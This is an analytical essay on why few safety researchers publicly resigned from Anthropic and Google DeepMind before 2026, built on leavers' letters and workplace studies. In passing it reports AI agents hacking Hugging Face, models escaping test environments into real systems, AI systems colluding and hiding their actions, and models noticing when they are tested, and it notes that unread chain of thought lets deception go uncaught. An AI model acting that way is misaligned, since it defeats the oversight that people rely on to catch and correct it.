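# Why Anthropic and Google DeepMind have seen few public safety resignations

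## What is to be explained, and the comparison with OpenAI

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build the most capable publicly available AI systems. Each employs safety researchers, who work on present harms, such as AI helping people write malware, and on the possibility that a future system escapes human control. Some of these researchers have quit, and a few have said publicly that they left because of the technology's dangers. Between 2024 and early 2026, most of those who said so had worked at OpenAI, and few had worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. During 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had prominent resignations of this kind. A good explanation of why they were scarce before then must also be consistent with how that period ended.

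### The two companies

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Citing several former employees, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group left mainly because its members thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. A *Wall Street Journal* account carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima also describes years of quarrels over power and credit, in which Dario Amodei refused to work with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and felt that its chief executive, Sam Altman, underplayed his contribution. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo that distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, from "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers of AI. He thought the ideal was 75%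 public good and 25% market. Nearly a dozen other employees left with the Amodeis. OpenAI had therefore lost one group of its most worried staff, at least partly over safety, well before 2024.

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the circle of AI safety researchers and policy experts, and many came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among the most neglected risks to humanity. The company had a safety team before it had a product. It has since grown to more than 5,000 people, and in November 2026 it listed on Nasdaq and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion. By then some former allies had become critics. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic's reputation for caution was strongest in roughly the years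 when public resignations were rare.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI research team, to form Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models and had about 6,000 employees in 2025. It remains one unit of a very large firm, and its staff may object to contracts that other parts of Google have signed. At least part of its appeal to recruits was scientific. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who joined in 2023, said in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) that it had been a dream company where she could sit close to "real scientists". One engineer's memory is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be careful about attributing both companies' few public safety resignations to a reputation for safety. DeepMind has still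 lost prominent staff. When Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive in August 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) described a restructuring that followed delayed models and a string of high-profile exits.

### The OpenAI departures of 2024

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its mission is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, for the benefit of all humanity. In mid-2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways for people to control systems more capable than themselves. Lawfare recounts that OpenAI publicly pledged a fifth of its computing power to this work. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team received only 1–2%. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within days,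 and three board members who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats.

Safety staff began to leave soon afterwards. The Decoder counted the departures between that November and the following May in *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. Two of the seven had spoken openly about why they left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, resigned in April 2024. He had joined hoping that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it came closer to AGI, but he "gradually lost trust" in its leaders, as he told Vox in an interview quoted by The Decoder. He also gave up shares he estimated at 85% or more of his family's net worth rather than sign a promise never to criticise the company.

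Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over its priorities and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Sutskever left the same week, but he wrote in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

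The larger figure dates from August 2024, when Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and about 16 were left. He described the departures as people "individually giving up", not as an organised protest. He could not speak for everyone's motives, but he suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. A spokesperson responded that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest systems.

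A drop from 30 to 16 within months is large, but it is a poor measure of protest because it is one former employee's estimate and includes everyone who left, whatever the reason. Goldman lists ten people who left besides Kokotajlo and quotes a safety reason from only one of them, Leike. So even at OpenAI, only a minority of those who left explained why in public.

### What counts as a public safety resignation

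A *public safety resignation* is a departure in which the employee publicly cites danger from the employer's AI, or from its use, as a reason for leaving. The employee may have other reasons, and the danger need not be real, since a resignation is evidence of what the employee believed and was willing to say. Several prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, have called the fear of human extinction overblown. A *quiet exit* is a departure motivated at least partly by safety, for which the employee gave no public reason at the time.

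Leike and Kokotajlo clearly fit the first definition. Sutskever does not, because he praised OpenAI when he left, and whether his was a quiet exit depends on motives he did not disclose. The classification of a departure can also change over time, as it did for William Saunders, a member of Superalignment. He resigned in February 2024 and said "no comment" when asked why. By August he and Kokotajlo had written to a Californian senator that OpenAI's complaints about a proposed AI safety law did not seem to be in good faith.

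The definition is broad in three ways, each of which changes the count for 2026. First, it includes people who did not work on safety. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic that September drew more notice than any before it, worked on how to train models. Robert O'Callahan, who quit Google the same month, was on a team designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. According to *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he thinks it is very probably irresponsible to pursue superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at present.

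The words "or from its use" cover objections to military work. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over a Google contract with the Pentagon that he thought lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. Liguori also left over military contracts, and Biddle expressly distinguishes her from colleagues in the industry who quit for fear that AI will turn on humanity. The distinction is less sharp than that, since she also called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea" in her letter to colleagues. An unknown number of others belong in the same group. Slashdot, in *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), quotes a BBC report on several DeepMind workers who had resigned or were leaving.

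Timing also affects the count. Bilal Chughtai, who worked on AGI safety at DeepMind, left in July 2026. He didn't say publicly until mid-September that AI might kill everyone and that time to prevent it might be running out, according to Reuters in *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). Anyone counting in August would have found no public reason for his departure.

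These five people (Coxon, O'Callahan, Turner, Liguori and Chughtai) are not a full list, but they show how much the count depends on the definition. The broad definition includes all five, one from Anthropic and four from Google. If only safety staff count, Turner and Chughtai remain and Anthropic has none. Excluding military objections as well leaves only Chughtai, and requiring people to give their reason when they leave removes him too. Leike meets all of these criteria. A strict enough definition could therefore make the contrast with OpenAI look unaffected by these five departures, while the broad one shows it breaking down. The broad definition is better here because the question is why employees did or did not resign in protest, and an engineer who speeds up training can do that as well as a safety researcher can.

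### The pattern and its limits

The clearest statement of the pattern is in *Fortune*'s report on Coxon's departure, which was an exception to it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, wrote that Anthropic had "largely avoided these rebukes" and that most public criticism had gone to OpenAI. On the same day, Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote for the Associated Press that both companies had seen high-profile resignations tied to safety in recent years. Both can be true, since a company can have had some such resignations and still far fewer than its rival. Neither reporter gives a count or includes DeepMind in the comparison. For DeepMind, the evidence is mostly the lack of DeepMind names in accounts of the period before 2026.

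OpenAI in 2024 is also a flawed basis for comparison. That year's departures came in the months after its board had tried and failed to remove its chief executive, and Kokotajlo told Goldman that this episode had "sealed the deal" for him. Anthropic and DeepMind had no comparable leadership crisis in those years. Some of the gap may be due to that crisis, in which case OpenAI's departures in 2024 need explaining more than the small number at its rivals.

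Small numbers also make a lack of public safety resignations harder to interpret. Suppose that five people leave a company over safety, and that each independently has a one-in-five chance of saying so publicly. The chance that none of them does is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, even if there is nothing special about the company's culture, contracts or pay.

### Five explanations and one question

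Observers have nonetheless looked for systematic causes, and five recur. The simplest is that people who join a company because they accept its case for building dangerous technology carefully will find less to resign over. Second, company shares may discourage both resignation and public criticism, since employees who leave early can forfeit unvested shares, and those who have left may still hold shares that criticism could make worth less. Third, researchers who lost faith in OpenAI had a rival to go to, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic (*OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026)), while those who lose faith in Anthropic have no obvious place to go. Fourth, contracts may forbid former employees to criticise the company. Finally, dissenters may stay, because employees who can argue with management, or even voice their fears publicly and keep their jobs, have less need to quit to be heard. Two senior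 Anthropic researchers publicly backed parts of Coxon's warning while remaining on the staff. Arguing internally is not always enough, however. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he fought the Pentagon contract from within before he gave up.

These explanations do not all account for the same thing. The number of public safety resignations in a given period is a product of three quantities:

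public safety resignations = staff × share who leave over safety × share of those leavers who say so publicly

Fit with the mission affects the second quantity, the proportion of safety researchers who leave over safety. Contract terms mostly affect the third, the proportion of those leavers who say publicly why they left. Owning company stock could lower either one. A fall in the third is *muting*, which means that as many people leave over safety but fewer of them speak. For example, suppose two companies each have 100 safety researchers. At the first, four leave over safety and half of them explain why. At the second, twenty leave over safety and a tenth of them explain why. Each company has two public safety resignations, so an outsider who reads only the news cannot tell that the second has lost five times as many people over safety.

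The central question is which of these companies Anthropic and DeepMind resembled before 2026, and so whether a reputation for safety leads fewer researchers to leave or leads those who leave to say less. Both are plausible. Researchers may stay because they believe their employer is more careful than the alternatives. The same belief may keep those who leave silent, because they fear that attacking the more careful company will only help a less careful one. A strong reputation could also encourage them to speak, because people would have more reason to listen to a rare critic from such a company. By Huamani's account, Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. They surely had more effect because Coxon had worked at Anthropic.

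## The public resignations and what the leavers said

The leavers' accounts are the most direct evidence about why they left. They are also some evidence about why others stayed, because several leavers described the colleagues they left behind. But the accounts come only from people who chose to speak, and people can misjudge their own motives or describe them too kindly. The accounts are therefore more useful for understanding how a particular cause can lead someone to leave or stay than for estimating how common that cause is.

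### Two early cases

The best-known departure from Google, Geoffrey Hinton's resignation in 2023, came before the period in question. Hinton had won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and later won a Nobel Prize in physics. Turner, the DeepMind researcher who quit over a Pentagon contract, writes that Hinton left so that he could warn about AI without considering how his warnings affected Google. On this account, Hinton felt less free to talk about the danger while he worked for a company that was building the technology, whereas Leike had objected to OpenAI's priorities. If others feel as Hinton did, a lack of public warnings from current employees is weak evidence of how worried they are. In 2025 Hinton told an interviewer that he was "very disappointed" that Google had gone back on its promise about military AI. Because he was famous, he also risked less by speaking out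 than most employees would.

Mrinank Sharma's last day at Anthropic was 9 February 2026. He had worked there since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team from its creation in early 2025, according to Landymore's *Doom and Gloom*. He had studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users, and built defences against people using AI for bioterrorism. He posted his farewell letter on X before work that day and reprinted it later that week as *Why I Left Anthropic*.

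He wrote that "the world is in peril" from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only from AI or bioweapons. He came closest to criticising his employer when he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He alleged no specific wrongdoing, and Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". He thanked his colleagues for their kindness and willingness to make difficult decisions, and said he hoped to write and perhaps take a degree in poetry.

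In a footnote, Sharma says that he had discussed the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one of them about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through "internal transparency and accountability". He would have liked to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented him. This is the clearest sign in any of the 2026 accounts that a contract limited what a leaver said. He was still free to say that he was troubled, so the agreements explain at most why the letter was vague. The documents also suggest that he tried to change the company before he left, as the internal-dissent explanation would predict, though he did not say how management responded.

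Whether Sharma's was a public safety resignation is debatable. AI is one of several perils in his letter, and his wish for a different kind of life is at least as prominent as his unease about Anthropic. I would count him, narrowly, because he linked his departure to pressure on the company's values and the company's business is building AI, but it would also be reasonable to leave him out. Others left Anthropic at about the same time without making any such statement. VKTR, a technology news site, names Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, who went to "start something new", and Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI. Leike had moved the other way, from OpenAI to Anthropic, which shows that safety researchers do not all rank the companies in the same order.

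### Turner and the Pentagon contract

Alex Turner left a much fuller record. He had been a research scientist at DeepMind since at least March 2024 and left on 9 June 2026, the date given in a short version of his story, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He published the long version in mid-July.

Turner's campaign began with a different issue. In January 2026 Department of Homeland Security officers killed at least two people, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He wrote to the chief executives of Google, Google Cloud and DeepMind, and none replied. In February the Pentagon demanded that AI suppliers accept "all lawful use" of their models, with no exception for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk, a label normally kept for compromised foreign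 firms. Turner wanted Google to refuse as well.

Turner judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that it could not easily replace a few stars. To put pressure on the company, he therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project. About 250 employees signed a petition to Dean within a day or two. In March, at Turner's prompting, Dean signed an amicus brief, a court submission by people outside the case, in support of Anthropic.

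Turner spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon instead. It had two main rules:

- Google's AI would not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement.
- Google's AI would not turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals whom nobody was already investigating.

The chief scientist would appoint seven senior staff to a review body that would advise on contracts. The body could not veto a contract, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose each time management overrode it. Turner also included some minor provisions that Google could concede in negotiation. An expert in military law told him the proposal was "actually pretty good".

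Dean did not take up the suggestion to head the review body. Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They sent Turner to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that an answer would take months, and the senior staff never gave him one. On 27 April the press reported that Google had signed the contract. Turner heard the news at 11:45 p.m. from a Signal group. The contract contained a statement that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner regards this wording as non-binding, and the agreement gave Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Google to refuse such work.

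Several Google managers had assured Turner that the company would never sign such a deal. According to Turner, managers commonly defended military work by saying that selling access to commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. Hassabis told an interviewer that DeepMind's principles had not changed and had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replied that Hassabis had co-written the February 2025 announcement that removed Google's bans on weapons and surveillance. Turner also notes, in Google's favour, that the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms in February 2026. Bloomberg found that it did so after an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of resources.

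Of the five explanations, Turner's account bears most on dissent inside the company. He could post criticism in a staff channel, where one message drew more than 125 heart reactions, and he could write to the chief executive and get an answer. He stayed while he thought he might win. Such channels probably delay resignations and may prevent some. But they also showed Turner clearly that Google would not listen, which gave him a stronger reason to leave and a more detailed story to tell than if he had never tried.

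He acknowledges that his motives were mixed. By February he already expected Google to sign the contract and was wondering whether he could do better safety work elsewhere. If Google had refused, he thinks he would have stayed "a few more months", so the contract may have affected when he left more than whether he left. He had no job to go to and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team, so the lack of an attractive employer did not keep him at Google.

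Turner objected mostly to how people would use the AI, but he also connected this to the fear that a system might escape control. Researchers can sometimes catch a model planning something harmful by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Turner expects the Pentagon to run Gemini on closed computers where, by default, nobody with the right training would read the chain of thought, though he admits he is guessing about the military's setup. A deceptive system would then be harder to catch and could do unusual damage there. He also kept his descriptions of private conversations brief and advised readers to give less weight to what they cannot verify. That is sensible, since Google's managers might describe the same months differently.

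### Jeff Dean and the 2018 pledge

In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought the pledge now obliged Dean to leave. In his essay he wrote that people who had signed it and stayed at Google had three honest options: explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, say they no longer held to it, or quit.

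Dean did quit, and on 5 August Turner added a note to the essay under a heading saying Dean had honoured his pledge. But according to the news report Turner quotes in that note, Dean and three colleagues were leaving to found a start-up. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had tried over several meetings to keep them, but they wanted "the fun–and the freedom" of a new company. Turner concedes that no public information connects the departure with the Pentagon.

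The start-up is the better-supported explanation. Three colleagues made the same choice, and more than three months had passed since the press reported the contract. The contract may still have made the start-up more attractive, and people with several reasons for leaving often mention the least awkward one. But nothing Dean reportedly said makes this a public safety resignation, and outsiders can't tell whether it was a quiet exit.

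### Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of text. He had done this work for three years, mostly at OpenAI, and had joined Anthropic only four months earlier.

Coxon said in seven posts on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He also accused executives and senior researchers of softening their language for the press while admitting their fear in private. He hoped that American companies would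 agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by urging other researchers to "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning.

In interviews he was milder about Anthropic than many who shared his posts may have realised. He told Axios, in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said models were becoming harder to monitor because they could now tell when researchers were testing them. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told *WIRED* that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI.

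Coxon resigned over a prediction, whereas Leike could point to computing power that his team had not received, and Turner to a signed contract. Coxon accepted that Anthropic was behaving better than its rival, but he left because he thought the race would eventually force it to behave worse. His resignation counts against the explanation based on fit with the mission, which holds that people stay at Anthropic because they think it is the most careful company. However, he had been there for four months and worked on making models more capable, so he may never have been the kind of committed recruit that the explanation is about.

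His case also complicates the idea that Anthropic is a refuge for people who have lost faith in OpenAI, because he had made that move himself and it did not settle his doubts. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. As for the other two explanations, equity and contracts, he resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have begun to vest, and whatever contracts he had signed did not stop him from criticising both employers by name on the day he left.

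Anthropic did not immediately reply to the Associated Press, although it had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflicted (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (quoted by the blogger paddo, 2026, in *I Agree With Jacob*).

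paddo also counted 169 million views of the thread within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. That fits the suggestion that the public listens harder to a critic from a company with a reputation for caution. But much else had changed since 2024. Over the summer of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. A similar thread from an OpenAI researcher that week might have spread almost as far.

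### Researchers who explained themselves after Coxon

Three days after the thread, a former leader of a safety research team at Anthropic published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He says he had left two weeks earlier and had planned to write about the decision in more detail "at some point", but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now.

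Benton agreed with Coxon that AI companies were on course to impose an unprecedented risk on society, and he included Anthropic. Hundreds of AI agents from OpenAI had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe partly through luck. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their systems were improving and to accept independent checks. He was joining METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, to work on this.

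Benton writes that many of his former colleagues are "terrified" by the risks of what they are building. They fear that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and that if they carry on, they may take part in enormous harm. The mission-based explanation is usually about people who trust their company and so have little to resign over. Benton describes people who have strong reasons to resign but stay because they think leaving would make things worse. Turnover would be low in both cases, so the two groups would be hard to tell apart from outside.

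Josh Engels, of DeepMind's AGI safety team, also spoke publicly that week. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that he too was joining METR. According to *谷歌研究员离职警告：AI风险太高，我们可能没时间了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he had left DeepMind about three weeks earlier, although he liked the job, and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He thought the chance of AI causing immense harm within five years was frighteningly high. Recent incidents in which AI systems colluded, broke into companies and hid what they were doing had added to his concern. He worried less about the damage in any single case than about what the cases implied about the reliability of increasingly autonomous systems.

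Chughtai, from the same DeepMind team, spoke publicly a few days later. In *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, Kanchwala summarises Chughtai's concern as being that AI is advancing faster than research on how to align it with human intentions.

A worried researcher who thinks Anthropic is the most careful AI company has no better AI company to join, but could leave for an organisation like METR. Benton and Engels wanted to examine AI companies from outside rather than join another one, and METR would pay them to do it. Such organisations may not be able to hire many people, though, and they are unlikely to match the pay of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Joining METR also gave both men an interest in persuading the public that outside checks matter, although they presumably took the job because they already believed this.

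The dates of these departures matter as much as the reasons. Of the seven researchers in the table, only Sharma and Coxon gave their reasons on the day they left.

| Researcher | Employer and work | Left (2026) | Explained in public | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Anthropic, safeguards research | 9 February | Same day | Pressure to set values aside |
| Turner | DeepMind, safety research | 9 June | Mid-July | The Pentagon contract |
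| Chughtai | DeepMind, AGI safety | July | Mid-September | AI progress outpacing alignment research |
| Engels | DeepMind, AGI safety | August | By 11 September | High chance of immense harm within five years |
| Benton | Anthropic, safety research | Late August | 11 September | A race to superintelligence without outside checks |
| Zarkesh | Anthropic, research infrastructure | Around the end of August | 26 November | Anthropic's effect on the race and on cooperation |
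| Coxon | Anthropic, pretraining | 8 September | Same day | A race to self-improving superintelligence |

Anyone counting safety resignations on the morning of 8 September would have known little or nothing about why Chughtai, Engels, Benton and probably Zarkesh had left or were leaving. Coxon's thread cannot have caused Benton, Engels or Chughtai to leave, since they had already left, but a larger share of leavers spoke publicly that week. Benton says Coxon prompted him to speak, and the timing suggests that Engels and Chughtai may have been prompted too. This is good evidence that whether people speak after leaving over safety can depend on whether anyone else has, and that public safety resignations could have been scarce earlier partly for this reason.

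### Zarkesh and the quiet exit

Shaya Zarkesh waited longest to speak publicly after leaving. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, at first to train models to operate computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He left after nearly two years. About three months later he published an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), dated 26 November and updated on 1 December. He wrote that he left "in part" because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

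His argument starts from a belief he once shared, that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. If that is true, there is an altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead, and compromises on safety that keep it there become easier to justify. The case also depends on distrusting the competitors, so Anthropic has a standing incentive to think badly of them. Viewing OpenAI more charitably would make it harder for Anthropic to defend its own acceleration on safety grounds.

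Zarkesh believes this explains how the company's strategy changed. At first its leaders were unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. Later they aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually they came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Meanwhile, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. Zarkesh also finds much to praise, crediting Anthropic with valuable safety research and real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. He describes Amodei as driven by "an immense care for the world".

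He thinks the same incentive affects individual employees, because people who see themselves as altruists find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm. Zarkesh says he did not grasp the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left, even though he was already questioning Anthropic's impact. While he worked there, he described its culture as a "hive mind", according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), which summarises a *Business Insider* report.

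If Zarkesh is right, fit with the mission reduces resignations in a less reassuring way than its defenders suppose. Some employees stay because they have examined the case for Anthropic and accept it, while others stay because examining it would hurt. Zarkesh gives himself as an example of the second group, and his own experience is better evidence than his guesses about colleagues. But he wrote the letter after three months and hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media, and he says his conviction grew during that time. The letter may therefore give safety a larger part in his decision than it had when he made it.

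Coxon, Benton and Zarkesh had quite different jobs at Anthropic, but all three describe people who continue because they distrust whoever would otherwise lead. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI". Their agreement is impressive, but less so because they didn't write independently. Benton had read Coxon's thread, and Zarkesh wrote when it was already famous.

The people who have left these companies over safety do not all share the same grievance, and they also draw different lessons. Zarkesh wants Anthropic to trust OpenAI more. He praises OpenAI for publishing closely guarded figures on how well its models predict text, which he hopes could help companies agree on a pace for AI development. Kokotajlo and Leike had left OpenAI because they no longer trusted its leaders' judgement.

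### What the silent leavers would add

Zarkesh left Anthropic quietly and explained his departure later. His case shows that quiet exits happen there, but not how common they are. If half of all quiet leavers eventually explain themselves, one late explanation suggests about two quiet exits. If only one in twenty does, it suggests about twenty. Nobody outside the company knows which figure is closer. Zarkesh says that "not many people leave Anthropic", which would limit the total, but that is his impression rather than a count.

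Ivan Vendrov, who had a junior role at Anthropic when it had about 40 employees, made his doubts about the company public more than three years later. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), published on 26 October 2026, describes events between October 2022 and May 2023. Within weeks of joining, he had doubts about the company's plan for making AI safe and about the ordinary commercial work meant to pay for it. He thought his colleagues were brilliant and the leadership "very responsive to criticism", but his doubts remained. By December he felt in his gut that the company was not doing what mattered, though he writes, "I can't win any of the arguments". He concluded that he needed to work harder and find better arguments.

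Vendrov is not a clear case of a safety-motivated leaver, because he was also tired from a previous start-up, had just come out of a long relationship and was not getting the projects he wanted. He wrote little down at the time, and he chose episodes he could share without breaching the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. But his memoir shows that private doubt existed at Anthropic when its reputation was strongest, and that a culture that welcomes argument can leave a doubter feeling that he is at fault.

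Late accounts like his are a rough test for muting. If Anthropic and DeepMind had quietly lost many people over safety in 2024 and 2025, the weeks after Coxon's thread would have been an excellent time for those people to say so. Journalists were looking for such stories, the public was paying attention, and Anthropic's chief executive had largely agreed with the critic. Yet Benton, Engels and Chughtai, the researchers who came forward that month, had all left since July. This makes a large hidden group of earlier leavers somewhat less likely but does not rule it out. People who left in 2024 may have moved on to other work, and some may have kept shares in Anthropic, which was about to go public.

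## What theory and studies of other workplaces predict

The leavers' accounts suggest several reasons why a worried researcher might stay, or leave and keep quiet. Each would have a different effect on how many people leave, how many of them speak out, and how much they argue with management first. Research by economists and psychologists on these choices in other workplaces makes the expected differences more specific.

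### From three terms to four

The share of staff who leave over safety depends on how many people leave for any reason and on how many of those leave over safety. Separating the two gives an identity with four terms:

public safety resignations in a year = staff × yearly leaving rate × share of leavers who go over safety × share of those who say so publicly

The identity is true by definition, so it explains nothing on its own, but any cause must change at least one of its terms. Anything that reduces exits lowers the leaving rate or the share of leavers who leave over safety, while muting lowers only the share of those safety leavers who give that reason publicly.

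Suppose a company has 2,000 staff and 10% of them leave each year. If 5% of the leavers go over safety and 40% of those say so publicly, then 200 people leave, ten of them over safety, and four say so publicly. Halving either the leaving rate or the share who say so publicly, if nothing else changes, cuts the four public resignations to two. But the number of people who leave quietly over safety is three if the leaving rate halves and eight if the share who say so publicly halves.

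The terms can also affect one another. Suppose the company halves its leaving rate by raising pay, but the only people this keeps are those who would otherwise have taken a better-paid job. The same ten people still leave over safety, although they are now 10% of leavers, and four still speak. A high retention rate therefore explains a lack of public safety resignations only if the company is retaining people who are worried about safety.

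The expected number of resignations also rises with headcount. At the rates in the example, a company of 500 people would have one public safety resignation a year and a company of 5,000 would have ten. Growth alone may explain some of the increase at Anthropic in 2026.

### Who joins and who leaves

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* that an organisation's character comes mainly from the kind of people in it. In his model, people apply to organisations whose goals resemble their own (attraction), organisations hire the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Over time the staff become more alike, and the founders' goals continue to influence who works there. Schneider warned that people who think alike may all fail to notice that their organisation needs to change.

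Schneider's model fits Anthropic's origins well. Its founders didn't fit at OpenAI, left, and attracted people who shared their worries. The model would predict that few early recruits would leave over safety, and that OpenAI, whose staff disagreed more about the danger, would lose more people over it. It would also predict that many of those who left would be recent arrivals who had found they didn't fit. Coxon, who left after four months, matches that prediction better than Zarkesh, who stayed for nearly two years.

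Schneider's reasoning also suggests that resignations could rise if a company's goals change, because the people it chose for the old goals would no longer fit. If Zarkesh is right about how far Anthropic's strategy has moved, some of its most committed early staff should be among those leaving. Fast hiring would also raise resignations, because a company that adds thousands of people can't choose each of them as carefully. Schneider's model doesn't predict whether the people who leave will be especially quiet or outspoken.

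*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano 2016) describes two field experiments on how much a company's good reputation is worth to recruits. The workers did not know they were taking part in research. In one experiment, Burbano posed as an employer on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for small payments. She showed some workers one of four messages about the company's gifts to charity and showed the others no message. Workers then stated which payments, from nothing to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute task. A random draw set the payment, and only those who had said they would accept that amount got the job, so nobody gained by overstating the payment they required.

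The 434 workers asked for 14.4 cents on average. Those who had read a charity message asked for about 12% less than the rest, an only marginally significant difference (p < 0.10). The effect was much clearer among workers with a perfect approval record. Among workers who read no message, those with perfect records asked for about 7 cents more than the others, and the messages removed most of that premium.

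The other experiment involved 79 applicants for two data-entry jobs at a real start-up. Applicants who read that the company aimed to be socially responsible bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average among those who did not. A few very high bids account for part of this gap. When Burbano dropped the top and bottom 2% of bids and controlled for applicants' backgrounds, the gap fell to about $33. The message also mentioned excellent customer service, and she could not separate the effect of that phrase from the effect of the social responsibility claim.

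She also asked the Mechanical Turk workers how they interpreted the charity messages. Those who took them as a sign that the employer would treat workers well tended to accept lower pay, whereas feeling good about the employer had no clear link with pay demands. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a reputation for responsibility can attract people with no special interest in the cause. But when Burbano (2019) measured willingness to do extra work in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, a message about charity increased it, especially among workers who cared most about helping others.

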